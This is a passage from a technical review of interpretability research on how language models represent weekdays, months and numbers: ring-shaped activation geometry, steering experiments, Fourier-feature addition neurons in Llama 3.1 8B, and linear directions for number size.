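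Wurgaft and colleagues compared distances in activation space with distances along the output curve. The table shows the correlations for weekdays, months and two tasks whose values do not wrap around.

| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

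The high values in the middle column are partly due to how the comparison is constructed. If two closed curves pass through the days in the same order, with fairly even gaps, distances along them have to be nearly proportional. This comparison involves no steering, so the points between the days also come from the fitted curves.

If the weekdays were evenly spaced on a flat circle, the straight-line distances between them would have a correlation of about 0.98 with the distances around the circle. The measured correlation of 0.89 suggests that the real curve bends through more than two dimensions, which makes the days more nearly equidistant. In the extreme case, where each day has its own perpendicular direction, every pair of days is equally far apart.

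### Why a straight path skips days

The researchers then moved the activation from one day's average to another's in 50 steps, for every pair of days, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability shifted to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle, tokens unrelated to weekdays were sometimes more probable than any single day.

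They attribute this to the straight line cutting through the inside of the ring, where ordinary activations don't occur. A flat circle with seven evenly spaced days shows how much this explains. If the day closest in angle is always the most likely output, each day ranks first for the following share of the line from Monday to Thursday.

| Path | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
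| Around the circle | 17% | 33% | 33% | 17% |
| Straight across the circle | 36% | 14% | 14% | 36% |
| Straight, with a perpendicular direction for each day | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Crossing a flat circle reduces the middle days' share of the path but doesn't remove it. The path also comes within 22% of a radius of the centre, where the seven days have similar scores, so an unrelated token can overtake them more easily. In the last row, the path mixes only Monday and Thursday, and Tuesday and Wednesday never have the highest score. If the real curve is somewhere between these cases, as the correlations suggest, we should expect the jumps.

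Wurgaft and colleagues added up the outputs' distances from the output curve along each path. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 along the activation curve and 0.93 along the straight line. For months, it was 0.36 and 1.09. The two methods also differ in how much of each prompt's activation they change. Steering along the curve changes only the 64 main axes, while their straight-line method replaces the entire activation, so some of the unnatural outputs could come from losing the information outside those axes. A straight path confined to the same 64 axes would be a fairer comparison.

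A reverse experiment gives better evidence for the curve itself. The researchers chose a smooth sequence of outputs and, starting from the straight line, searched for activations that would produce it. During the search, the path bent towards the activation curve. On a measure of fit where 1 is a perfect match, the resulting paths scored 0.77 for weekdays and 0.75 for months, compared with 0.42 and 0.32 for straight lines.

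### Seven steps at layer 2

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, fitted the same kind of curve but steered much earlier in the network. Their main prompts are short sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They edited the token for the day in layer 2 and measured the effect on layer 28 and the output at the final full stop. With a for the original activation, c for the average activation of the day in the prompt, and σ(u) for the point at position u on the curve, the edit is

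x = a + σ(u) − c

As u moves around the ring at constant speed, the output of Llama 3.1 8B changes little near each day and quickly between days. This contrast grows from layer to layer, so the last layer alone doesn't produce it.

They also measured sensitivity, which is how much layer 28 changes when the activation in layer 2 changes slightly. Their map of the ring and the area around it has seven low points, one at each day. These low-sensitivity regions extend inwards and outwards like spokes, so the day depends much more on the angle than on the distance from the centre, as in the earlier map of Mistral's top answers. The table shows sensitivity between days divided by sensitivity at the days, for small changes in different directions.

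| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction outside the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The evidence for steps along the ring is strong in Llama and Mistral, but the evidence that only the seven days correspond to ordinary activations is weaker. It relies on earlier findings that ordinary activations lie in regions where small changes in any direction have little effect. The contrast in sensitivity is only 12% in Llama and absent in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet know whether low sensitivity reliably identifies ordinary activations.

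The steps might also occur because the vocabulary contains seven day names and steering makes the model switch from one to another. The names have only about 2% of the total probability at the end of these sentences, but steering still changes their logits a great deal. Gupta and colleagues therefore removed the 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) by setting their logits to minus infinity, then recalculated the probabilities. The overall change in the output became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained.

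Random sets of 14 tokens showed the same pattern. The tokens whose logits followed the seven steps most closely had nothing to do with weekdays, and their output vectors were no more similar to the day names' vectors than those of random tokens. The day names therefore make the steps stronger but don't fully explain them.

### What lies between two days

If the ring is continuous, some inputs should fall between the days. Time of day is an obvious candidate, because Engels and colleagues saw shifts for "very early" and "very late". Gupta and colleagues tested it with sentences that give a clock time and a day. Early times moved the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, but never by more than 6.3°. Neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, so if the angle encoded the time, the start and end of a day should be roughly 25° on either side of its centre.

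The plane of the weekday ring holds almost no information about clock time, since 99.8% of the measured variation between hours lies outside it. Phrases such as "very rainy" shift the angle on the ring about as much as phrases about time do, which suggests that these small shifts are not specific to time.

They then tested whether the model uses these shifts, with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or 72 seconds. An edit of the same size off the ring, in the direction that separates "late" from "early", moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This is convincing evidence that the model does not use the ring to predict the time of day, because the edit along the ring barely changed the predicted hour while the edit in another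 direction did.

The activations may also encode uncertainty about the day. Gupta and colleagues used thousands of sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying the days and how strongly the wording favoured one of them. As the wording became more balanced, the activation at the final full stop moved towards the centre of the ring. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle stayed close to one of the two days. Wurgaft and colleagues found a compatible result in Llama 3.1 70B. When they asked it to add as many as 20 days, which makes it less certain of the answer, the activations for larger numbers formed separate rings. In both results, uncertainty has its own dimension, separate from the arc between two days.

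For natural text, Gupta and colleagues analysed layer 28 activations from 32,799 web page excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day. The gaps between days did not look empty at first, because activations for the same day were scattered over a typical distance of 0.65 ring radii, compared with 0.90 between neighbouring days.

To find the cause, they replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six, keeping the preceding text the same. This text mostly shifted all seven days together without rotating the ring. Subtracting this shift reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii and left seven clear clusters. An activation can therefore land between two days on a plot because of its context, without representing anything between them.

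This test could not have found "weekend", because every excerpt ends in the name of a day. "Weekend" and "winter" remain the best candidates for meaningful points between days or months, but Engels and colleagues only plotted them, and nobody has shown that the model uses those positions.

### How much of the disagreement is real

Gupta and colleagues repeated their measurements on the weekday arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. Steering the day in the question at layer 2 again produced steps, and steering the answer position at layer 28 produced smooth changes.

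The choice of layer therefore matters a lot. At layer 28, few layers remain, so a point between two days translates fairly directly into a mixture of their logits, whereas at layer 2, more than 20 layers can still push an in-between activation towards one of the days. The effect of the layer is hard to isolate, though, because the edits also target different tokens. The layer-28 edit can't be repeated at layer 2, where the answer position contains no usable information about the day.

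The wording of the prompts seems to matter less. In Llama, the sensitivity contrast along the ring is about the same for arithmetic questions (3.56) and ordinary sentences (3.71). The contrast is similar even though weekday names have 74% of the probability after a question and 2% after a sentence, which makes a question more likely to turn any edited activation into some mixture of days.

The measures also differ in whether they can detect steps. The correlation of 0.99 compares two curves fitted to unedited activations and outputs, so it cannot detect them. The total distance from the output curve wouldn't detect them either, because a model that stayed on Monday, switched quickly to Tuesday and stayed there would remain close to the curve and score well. Gupta and colleagues measured how quickly the output changes, which can detect steps.

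Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the smooth changes at layer 28. Wurgaft and colleagues take them as evidence that the curve reflects how the model organises the concept. But the results on time, uncertainty and natural text make it more likely that the curve joins seven separate states, and that the smoothness comes from mixing their output probabilities. This may be specific to weekdays, since a week has only seven values. Gupta and colleagues left continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

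### Turning Monday into Thursday

The shape of the path hardly matters for a complete change of day. The simplest edit from Monday to Thursday adds Thursday's average activation minus Monday's. Gupta and colleagues' formula gives exactly the same vector when u reaches Thursday, because the curve passes through the averages. As with digits on a circle, this vector works only from Monday, so we should not expect adding it to Tuesday to give Friday.

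The path matters when the edit is too weak or too strong. On the flat circle, adding half the vector puts the activation near the centre, where no day stands out. Adding 80% puts it within 8° of Thursday's angle, and adding 120% puts it within 4°. If the spokes in layer 2 work as the sensitivity map suggests, a moderate error in strength should do little harm in that layer. Someone who wants the model to divide its probability between neighbouring days has more reason to follow the curve, and to do it in a late layer.

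Whether steering works also depends on the token position and the layer. In the arithmetic questions, steering the weekday token replaces the day in the question. If Thursday replaces Monday, the model should answer "two days after Monday" with Saturday. This worked about 70% of the time up to layer 14 but had stopped working by layer 22. Steering the answer position replaces the answer itself, which failed until layer 18 and worked 83% of the time by layer 31.

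An independent comparison gives mixed support for using a curve. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) steered models towards random points on several shapes fitted to the weekdays while the models responded to unrelated requests. Another language model judged whether the responses mentioned days, read fluently and followed the request. The score, from 0 to 2, also rewards variety in the days mentioned. The table compares the best method of each kind in three models with simply asking the model to mention a day.

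| Method | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| Single direction | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.73 |
| Flat subspace around the average | 1.84 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| Closed curve | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |

A single direction does badly in every model, as we would expect for a concept with seven values. The curve works best only in Gemma. In Llama 3.1 8B, where Wurgaft and colleagues showed that the curve had an advantage over a straight line, it does worse than a flat subspace. Appapogu and colleagues steered that model at layer 19 and did not test whether a chosen point produces a chosen day, so their result doesn't contradict the smooth transitions at layer 28. It shows that the advantage of following the curve depends on the model, the layer and the purpose of the edit.

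## How Llama 3.1 adds months and weekdays in base ten

In May 2026, Feucht and colleagues reported that Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then turning 14 into February. The model does this addition in the same place as it does "6+8=", and represents the sum on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. None of these circles has a period of 12, which would let the model get from August to February by moving halfway around.

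### Errors after December

The researchers asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and "What day is three days after Friday?", and similar questions about the hour on a 24-hour clock. They tried every starting value with every offset up to two full cycles, so the months task has 12 × 24 = 288 questions. For comparison, they gave the model plain sums of numbers from 1 to 100, and it got 97.2% of them right.

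| Task | Offsets up to one cycle | All offsets | Answer within the starting cycle | Answer in a later cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81.9% | 65.3% | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 71.4% | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 97.0% | 70.8% | 100% | 60.6% |

When asked which month comes up to twelve months after a given month, Llama 3.1 made 26 mistakes in 144 questions, all on questions that run past December. We would expect this if the model adds ordinary numbers, because a sum above 12, such as 14, needs a further step before it becomes a month. If the model instead rotated around a circle of months, four months after October would be no harder than four months after January, because both are a turn of 120°.

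Llama 3.1 doesn't seem to treat the task as explicit modular arithmetic. When Feucht and colleagues asked it for (a + b) mod 12 over the same range of sums, it did worse than on the questions about months.

### Where the month and the offset meet

To find where the addition happens, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search at the last token of the prompt. They searched every layer, before and after the MLP, for separate subspaces representing the starting month, the offset and the answer. The table shows how often a swap in layer 18 had the predicted effect.

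| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Just before this MLP, an experimenter can swap the month and the offset separately. Just after it, the success rate for swapping the month drops by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the answer starts to work. Much of the combining of month and offset must therefore happen in the MLP. The evidence is less clear for plain sums, where the two numbers are already hard to separate before the MLP.

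The researchers also looked for the circles of weekdays and months, using circular probes on the five main axes of the activations. At the token for the starting month or day, they found a circle in layers throughout the model. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the inputs had been combined. A circle with little variance could lie outside the five main axes, so the probes could have missed one in layer 18. But the circle's late appearance fits the smooth curve of answers that Wurgaft and colleagues found at the same position in layer 28.

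A different task provides independent evidence for this depth. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) told the model that a conference runs from, say, January to March, and that the same length of time separates May from a later month, which the model had to supply. The two-month gap isn't in the prompt, so the model has to infer it. They split the last token's activation into parts that depend on one month, on a pair of months, or on all three.

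In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the part for the first pair of months, which reflects the gap between them, lowered accuracy most in layers 15 to 17. From layer 18, the part that depends on all three months became organised by the answer, and removing it sharply lowered accuracy. Arora and colleagues found a similar sequence in six other models. They could also move the gap from a question about hours into one about months with little loss of accuracy, which supports the idea that the tasks share a mechanism. However, their measure detects answers that repeat every twelve months, and they did not check whether the model first computes a sum such as 14, so their results are stronger evidence for where the calculation happens than for which base it uses.

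### Swapping a sum into a month question

If the model represents 14 the same way for "6+8=" and for "six months after August", swapping the answer between the two prompts should have predictable effects. Feucht and colleagues merged the answer subspaces for plain sums and for months into one larger subspace, then copied the activation in that subspace from one prompt to the other.

Copying activations from "6+8=" into any question about months should produce February, because 14 − 12 = 2. When the copy was made at layer 18, the model gave the predicted month about as often as it correctly answers comparable month questions without an edit. The swap also worked for weekdays and hours, with at least 40% accuracy in all three tasks. The model did not answer the month and weekday questions with the copied number, so later layers must have converted 14 into a month.

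In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into any plain sum should make the model answer 14. The model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. This is the better evidence that it computes an ordinary sum first. Three months after June and twelve months after September are both September, but the sums are 9 and 21, and copying from these prompts made the model write different numbers. Copying never raised the probability of a month, as it might have if layer 18 had already represented the answer as September.

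The swap can also show where some of the model's mistakes occur. When the model had answered a month question wrongly, such as what month is twenty months after October, 63% of the swaps revealed the correct sum (30 in this example). The model had often added correctly and then made an error converting the sum to a month.

Feucht and colleagues suggest that the extra 100 appears because the sums for months are small, so the model never needs the hundreds digit. The periods also support this explanation. All six divide 100, so adding 100 makes a whole number of turns around every circle, and 14 and 114 land on the same points. The model must use other information to tell them apart in an ordinary sum, and a question about months may not supply it.

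### Setting the sum to 6

Feucht and colleagues then changed the sum directly, without copying anything from another prompt. They trained circular probes on plain sums, one for every period T up to 150. The six periods listed above include the ones the probes recovered best, as well as 50 and 100, which the researchers chose partly because they fit base ten. They then used these probes to change the sum in questions about months, which were not in the training data for the probes.

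For each period, the probe's cosine and sine readings, c and s, give a point with radius r = √(c² + s²). The edit keeps the radius, replaces the angle with the one for the target sum, and writes the difference back into the activation:

h′ = h + Σ [ (α·r·cos θ − c)·w_c/‖w_c‖² + (α·r·sin θ − s)·w_s/‖w_s‖² ]

Here w_c and w_s are the probe directions, θ is 360° × (target sum)/T, and the total runs over the chosen periods. The factor α sets the strength, and only α = 1 leaves the radius unchanged.

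When asked "What month is four months after March?", the model should answer July, because 3 + 4 = 7. To make it answer June, the edit has to set the sum to 6, which requires rotating by a different angle on each circle that the researchers used for months.

| Period | Angle for 7 | Angle for 6 | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° |
| 5 | 144° | 72° | −72° |
| 10 | 252° | 216° | −36° |
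| 20 | 126° | 108° | −18° |
| 50 | 50.4° | 43.2° | −7.2° |

Suppose the period-10 circle has radius 1. The cosine and sine readings are then −0.31 and −0.95 for 7, and −0.81 and −0.59 for 6. With α = 1, the edit subtracts 0.50 from the cosine reading and adds 0.36 to the sine reading. The other four circles change in the same way, and together the circles represent 6.

This was not enough in practice, so Feucht and colleagues used α = 10 in all their experiments, which moves the period-10 point to (−8.09, −5.88), far outside the range of ordinary activations. At that strength, the intended answer stood out in the average output for all four tasks, although results varied a good deal between prompts. For example, they could steer "seven months after January" to most months, but mostly failed to steer "three months after January".

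They published the results as plots, without an overall success rate. Yudin (2026), an independent researcher, repeated the experiment in *Algorithms in a real LLM* and reported that the intended answer ranked first for 60% of plain sums and 65% of questions about months. For weekdays, the rate ranged from 44% to 55% across runs, compared with 14% by chance.

### Why the edit has to be so strong

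Feucht and colleagues infer from the high α that the Fourier features in layer 18 may not fully override what later layers compute. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from the interpretability company where several of the researchers work, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for the same reason.

When Yudin varied the strength, α = 5 worked best, which is lower than the original strength but still five times the natural radius. The success rate rose from 45% to 65% for weekdays and from 66% to 79% for months.

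Another part of the explanation may be that the probe directions differ from those that later layers use. Juan and colleagues compared Fourier directions in the same model with a subspace learned by distributed alignment search for plain arithmetic. The most Fourier-like directions in that subspace had an average squared cosine of only 0.13 with the Fourier directions, or a cosine of about 0.36. A step along a Fourier direction would then move the activation only about a third as far in the subspace that controls the answer. If the same holds for the probes that Feucht and colleagues used, the mismatch would account for a factor of about three.

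The model may also hold the sum in more than one form. When Yudin removed the twelve probe directions (a cosine and a sine for each of the six periods) from layer 18, accuracy fell only from 66% to 62% for months and from 92% to 86% for plain sums. So the model mostly works without these directions, even though they can control the answer. But in another experiment in the same post, removing directions found by newly trained probes at just one layer (18, 19 or 20) cut accuracy on weekdays from 69% to about 25%. Yudin does not explain why the two results for layer 18 differ so much, so the evidence for a second form is suggestive at best.

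Success fell when Yudin edited layers 18 to 22 together, with α = 10 in each, even though this would change any copies held in those layers. It dropped from 60% to zero for months and from 44% to 6% for weekdays, probably because the combined change was too large for later layers to handle.

### Which number is Monday?

Months have a standard numbering, with August as 8, but weekdays have no equally standard one. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from weekday questions into plain sums, the resulting numbers were 4 higher than expected with Monday as 1, so they made sense only with Monday as 5 and Sunday as 11. Steering, however, worked best when the researchers counted Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They acknowledge that this is messy and that they have no good explanation.

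The two numberings may be compatible. For weekdays, the researchers steered only the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, which set the last digit of the sum but not its size. If Monday is 5, the smallest possible sum is 6, for one day after Monday, so a last digit of 0, 1 or 2 must belong to a larger sum such as 10, 11 or 12. Under that numbering, 10 to 12 are Saturday to Monday, and 13 to 16 are Tuesday to Friday. Reading the steered digits 0 to 6 as 10 to 16 therefore gives exactly the numbering that worked best for steering.

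This is only arithmetic on the published offsets. It leaves some digits ambiguous, since a 6 could also stand for 6 itself and mean Tuesday. Steering the period-20 circle as well would test it, because 6 and 16 are on opposite sides of that circle.

### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues next looked for the neurons in layer 18 that compute the sum. For an input h, each neuron in Llama's gated MLP computes

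output = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h) × d

SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU, g and u are the directions the neuron reads from, and d is the direction it writes to. The researchers measured what share of d's length lies inside the answer subspace for plain sums, and kept the neurons with a share above 0.4, a threshold they chose by eye. A random direction would have a share of about 0.06, far below the threshold, but most of what the selected neurons write could still lie outside the subspace.

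The selection left 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP. The same threshold gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28. This is strong evidence that the model reuses the same neurons across tasks, since the researchers had learned the subspace for each task separately.

Each neuron's activation rises and falls with the sum at one of the six periods, and the neuron writes to the circle with the same period. Neurons with different periods write in perpendicular directions, so each group can compute its part of the sum without interfering with the others. The two neurons with the largest period, 100, matter only for plain sums.

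In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons receive the starting value mainly through one of their two inputs and the offset mainly through the other. For example, one neuron with period 5 has a gate that opens when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, such as 15:00. Its other input is large when the offset is one more than a multiple of 5, such as 6 or 11 hours. The product of the two is large only when both conditions hold, in which case the sum leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5.

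For "four hours after 18:00", several neurons in each group push in different directions on their circle, and the total points roughly to the position for 22, so no single neuron has to get the whole answer right. This resembles the clock algorithm that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed, which also needs products of the two inputs, but the resemblance is weaker for plain sums, where all 28 neurons read both numbers through both inputs.

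To test whether the model needs these 28 neurons, Feucht and colleagues set their activations to zero. In a separate test, they kept the 28 and set every other neuron in that MLP to zero. The table covers offsets of up to one cycle. For three of the tasks, the unedited model's accuracy is slightly lower than in the first tests.

| Task | Unedited | Only the 28 in layer 18 | Without the 28 | With the 28 reversed in sign | Chance |
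|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

Removing the 28 neurons lowers accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while removing every other neuron in that MLP lowers it only to 86%. Most of the additional errors in the second case involve two large numbers, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons with long periods. Reversing the signs of the activations lowers accuracy more than setting them to zero, which makes sense because reversal points to the opposite side of each circle instead of just removing the signal.

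*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) repeated the removal, and accuracy fell by a nearly identical amount, from 94.3% to 23.6%. It also examined transcoders, sparse networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output. Removing 87 transcoder features for addition lowered accuracy to 30.6%, so these features did not isolate the calculation any better than 28 ordinary neurons did.

However, the model still got 37% of the month questions right without the 28 neurons, more than four times the chance rate, so they are not the whole mechanism. Their role also varies with the wording. When Feucht and colleagues asked what time a flight leaves if it is a given number of hours away, the model got 39% right. Keeping only the 28 neurons lowered this to 20%, and removing them lowered it to 23%, so the other neurons in the layer mattered at least as much for this wording.

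Two of the 28 neurons have a period of 2 and handle parity. One responds when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers give an even sum. Within the answer subspace, they write along almost the same line (cosine 0.997), but the second neuron's activation is always negative, so they push in opposite directions. When Feucht and colleagues removed only these two neurons, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours. If the sum is 14 (February), the neighbours are 13 (January) and 15 (March). Short periods played the same role in GPT-2 XL.

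Other work suggests that language models reuse arithmetic neurons more widely. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) searched Llama 3 8B for the neurons important to written sums, code and word problems, treating each format separately. The three sets overlapped most when they contained roughly the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less when they were larger. This suggests that the formats share a small set of important neurons alongside more specialised ones, though it doesn't show that the shared neurons use Fourier features.

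### One model, forward offsets and the step to February

Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B and caution that the mechanism may not exist in other models. In preliminary tests on Qwen 2.5 7B, Yudin found strong probes only for periods 2 and 100. Juan and colleagues' Fourier steering worked about as often as chance in Gemma 4 12B, which may do the addition in some other form.

The questions also covered only forward offsets. They did not include subtraction, such as "What month is four months before July?", or counting the months between two dates. The conference task that Arora and colleagues used does require finding a gap between dates, and the answer emerges at a similar depth, but nobody has checked whether the same 28 neurons compute it.

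The largest gap in the account is how the model turns the sum into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not study this step, even though their swaps suggest that many of the model's wrong answers arise there. Later layers have to turn 14 into February and 4 into April, although the two numbers have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. They are on opposite sides of the period-20 circle, so the later layers could use that circle to determine whether to subtract 12.

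## Number size as a single direction

If a model stores numbers along a straight line, adding one vector can raise any of them by the same amount, which is not possible with a circle or with ten separate digit directions. Since 2024, researchers have found lines for number size in several of the models that also store digits on circles. Adding a vector along such a line can make a model give a larger sum, a later birth year or a different answer about which of two numbers is greater, but this method has been much less useful for producing an exact number.

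### Pushing an answer upwards

Zhu et al. gave Llama 2 and Mistral 7B addition problems with two- to ten-digit numbers. They trained linear probes to read each number's size from the activation at its last digit. Because the numbers covered a wide range, the probes predicted log₂ of each number. The predictions correlated closely with the true values in every layer, and a small nonlinear network did no better. But in every layer, fewer than half of the predictions were within 1% of the true number.

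To test whether Mistral uses this information, they scaled the probe's direction for the answer to length 2 and added it to the activations in six consecutive layers while the model answered four-digit additions. In layers 14 to 19, this made the answer larger 73% of the time, far more often than their baseline edit did. For 2936 + 3519, the model answered 12515 instead of 6455. The same edit produced gibberish in layers 0 to 5 and left the answer unchanged in layers 25 to 30.

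This is a lenient test, because any larger number counts as a success. Zhu et al. also tried to set an exact value. If w is the probe's weight vector, the edit

h′ = h + s·w/‖w‖²

raises the probe's reading by exactly s. The model kept giving its original answer. They suggest that the edit moves the activation out of the region that real numbers occupy. The step may also have been too small, since this is the shortest step that changes the reading by s, and the difference between the activations for two real numbers is usually much longer. Levy and Geva had no more success when they adapted the method to Llama 3.

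### Birth years and populations

A model can also store numbers that do not appear in the prompt, such as the year a person was born. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, looked for such numbers in Llama 2, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B. For each of six properties, they asked about 1,000 well-known people or places, with questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?", and saved the activation at the end of the name. They then used partial least squares, a regression method that finds the few directions along which the activations and the model's answers vary together.

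In Llama 2 13B, seven such directions predicted the stated birth year with an R² of 0.91. The fit was also good for death year, population, latitude and longitude, but poor for elevation (R² of 0.43). Most of the information about a property lay in two to six dimensions, so representing it as a single direction is a simplification.

For each edit, they added one direction in five neighbouring layers, at up to four tokens around the end of the name. Strengths of −1 and 1 are the ends of the range they tried. The table shows some of Llama 2 13B's answers about the philosopher Karl Popper and the German town of Zittau.

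| Strength of edit | Popper's birth year | Zittau's population |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1880 | 12,000 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 25,000 |
| 0 | 1902 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 1902 | 10 million |
| 0.2 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.5 | 1964 | 7.5 billion |
| 1 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |

The answers move in the right direction, but in jumps. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model may be more likely to output numbers that are common in its training text, such as the populations of China (1.3 billion) and the world (7.5 billion). The column for Popper shows results for the most orderly of the six directions they tried. The direction that best matched birth years in the regression was less orderly, giving 1882, 1619 and 1815 as the edit became more negative.

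For each property, the researchers took 100 people or places left out of the fit and measured how closely the order of the model's stated values matched the order of the edit strengths, where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.85 in Llama 2 13B and 0.65 in Llama 2 7B. Because this measure uses only the order, edits that move a birth year by three years score as well as edits that move it by three hundred.

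The same edits also had large side effects on the answers to questions about other properties, with average correlations of 0.58 in the larger model and 0.53 in the smaller one. Some of this is reasonable, since a person born later usually dies later. But in the smaller model, the side effects were almost as strong as the intended effects. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that different properties in that model may share one general scale from small to large, which the model turns into a year or a population depending on the question.

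El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, applied the same kind of edit to questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They added the birth-year direction at the second name and counted how often the yes-or-no answer changed. For both birth and death years in Llama 3 8B, the edit changed more answers than a random direction did, but only in the first half of the layers. For latitude, the advantage was much smaller, but the model got only 56% of those comparisons right even without the edit. The edit to birth years also worked in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, though the Qwen result is less informative because that model got at most 58% of the comparisons right with any of the ten prompts.

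### Why equal steps multiply

The effect of adding a vector depends on how the numbers are spaced along the line. If the spacing is even, the vector adds a fixed amount to the number. If the spacing is logarithmic, 10 is as far from 20 as 100 is from 200, and the vector multiplies the number by a fixed factor. For example, a vector that turns 5 into 7 would also turn 70 into 98.

Several results support a compressed scale, on which the gaps between numbers shrink as the numbers grow. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports this pattern along directions found by principal component analysis. A method trained to predict the numbers' values did not show the pattern, perhaps because such training favours directions along which the values look evenly spaced.

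*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) compares logarithmic spacing with even spacing. Weber's law is the finding in psychology that the smallest difference people can notice grows in proportion to the size of what they are comparing. Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into short sentences and measured the distance between the activations for each pair of numbers. In the layers of Llama 3 8B where the pattern was strongest, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variation in these distances, while differences between the numbers themselves explained 14% to 32%. Logarithmic spacing also fitted better in every layer tested in the second half of Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

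Cacioli cites Zhu et al. as evidence that numbers are evenly spaced, but their probes predict the logarithms of the numbers. The word "linearly" in their title means that the probe is a linear function of the activation, so the two findings agree.

A model can represent a number's size on a logarithmic scale and also represent its digits on circles. Cacioli attributes 55% to 63% of the variation in distances to log size and 8% to 15% to how many digits a number has. This comparison does not measure how much the digits themselves matter. Of the 17 numbers above 9 in the set, 16 end in 0, so a code for the last digit would hardly show up. Cacioli planned to look for periodic structure only if the other models fitted poorly, which they did not.

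An experiment by Zhu et al. gives better evidence that models use both kinds of information. Mistral has one token per digit, and a probe can read the size of the whole number 9999 from the activation at its last digit. In layer 8, the researchers copied that activation to the last digit of 5678 in the sum 5678 + 1234. The model answered 6913, as if only the final 8 had become a 9. If it took the whole number from that position, it should have answered 11233, the sum of 9999 and 1234. Copying the first digit's activation gave 10912, the answer to 9678 + 1234.

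The spacing also makes a size direction poorly suited to setting a last digit. On a log₂ scale, the numbers from 1 to 1,000 span about 10 units, and changing 423 to 424 is a step of 0.0034. On the period-10 circle, the same change is a turn of 36°. An edit along the line would have to be accurate to about one part in 3,000 of the range, while an edit on the circle can be off by 10° and still be closest to the right digit. Comparing two numbers needs much less precision, unless they are close together.

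### Which of two numbers is larger

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) traces step by step how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares two numbers. The prompt gives one worked example and then asks for "the maximum of" two numbers. The model answers correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers.

At the token where the first number ends, the layer 13 activations lie on a curve when plotted along their first and third main axes. The researchers used distributed alignment search, training a one-dimensional swap to change the model's answer, and found one direction, u, along which the activations' position rises with the number's size.

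The comparison itself takes place at the end of the second number. One attention head in layer 14 reads the first number's size and writes it there along a new direction, v₁. The second number's size is already present along another direction, v₂, and the residual stream adds the two:

x = f₁(y₁)·v₁ + f₂(y₂)·v₂

Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, and f₁ and f₂ turn each one into a position along its direction. The two directions are almost perpendicular (cosine −0.08), so the sizes don't interfere with each other. They form a plane in which a straight line separates the pairs whose first number is larger from the rest.

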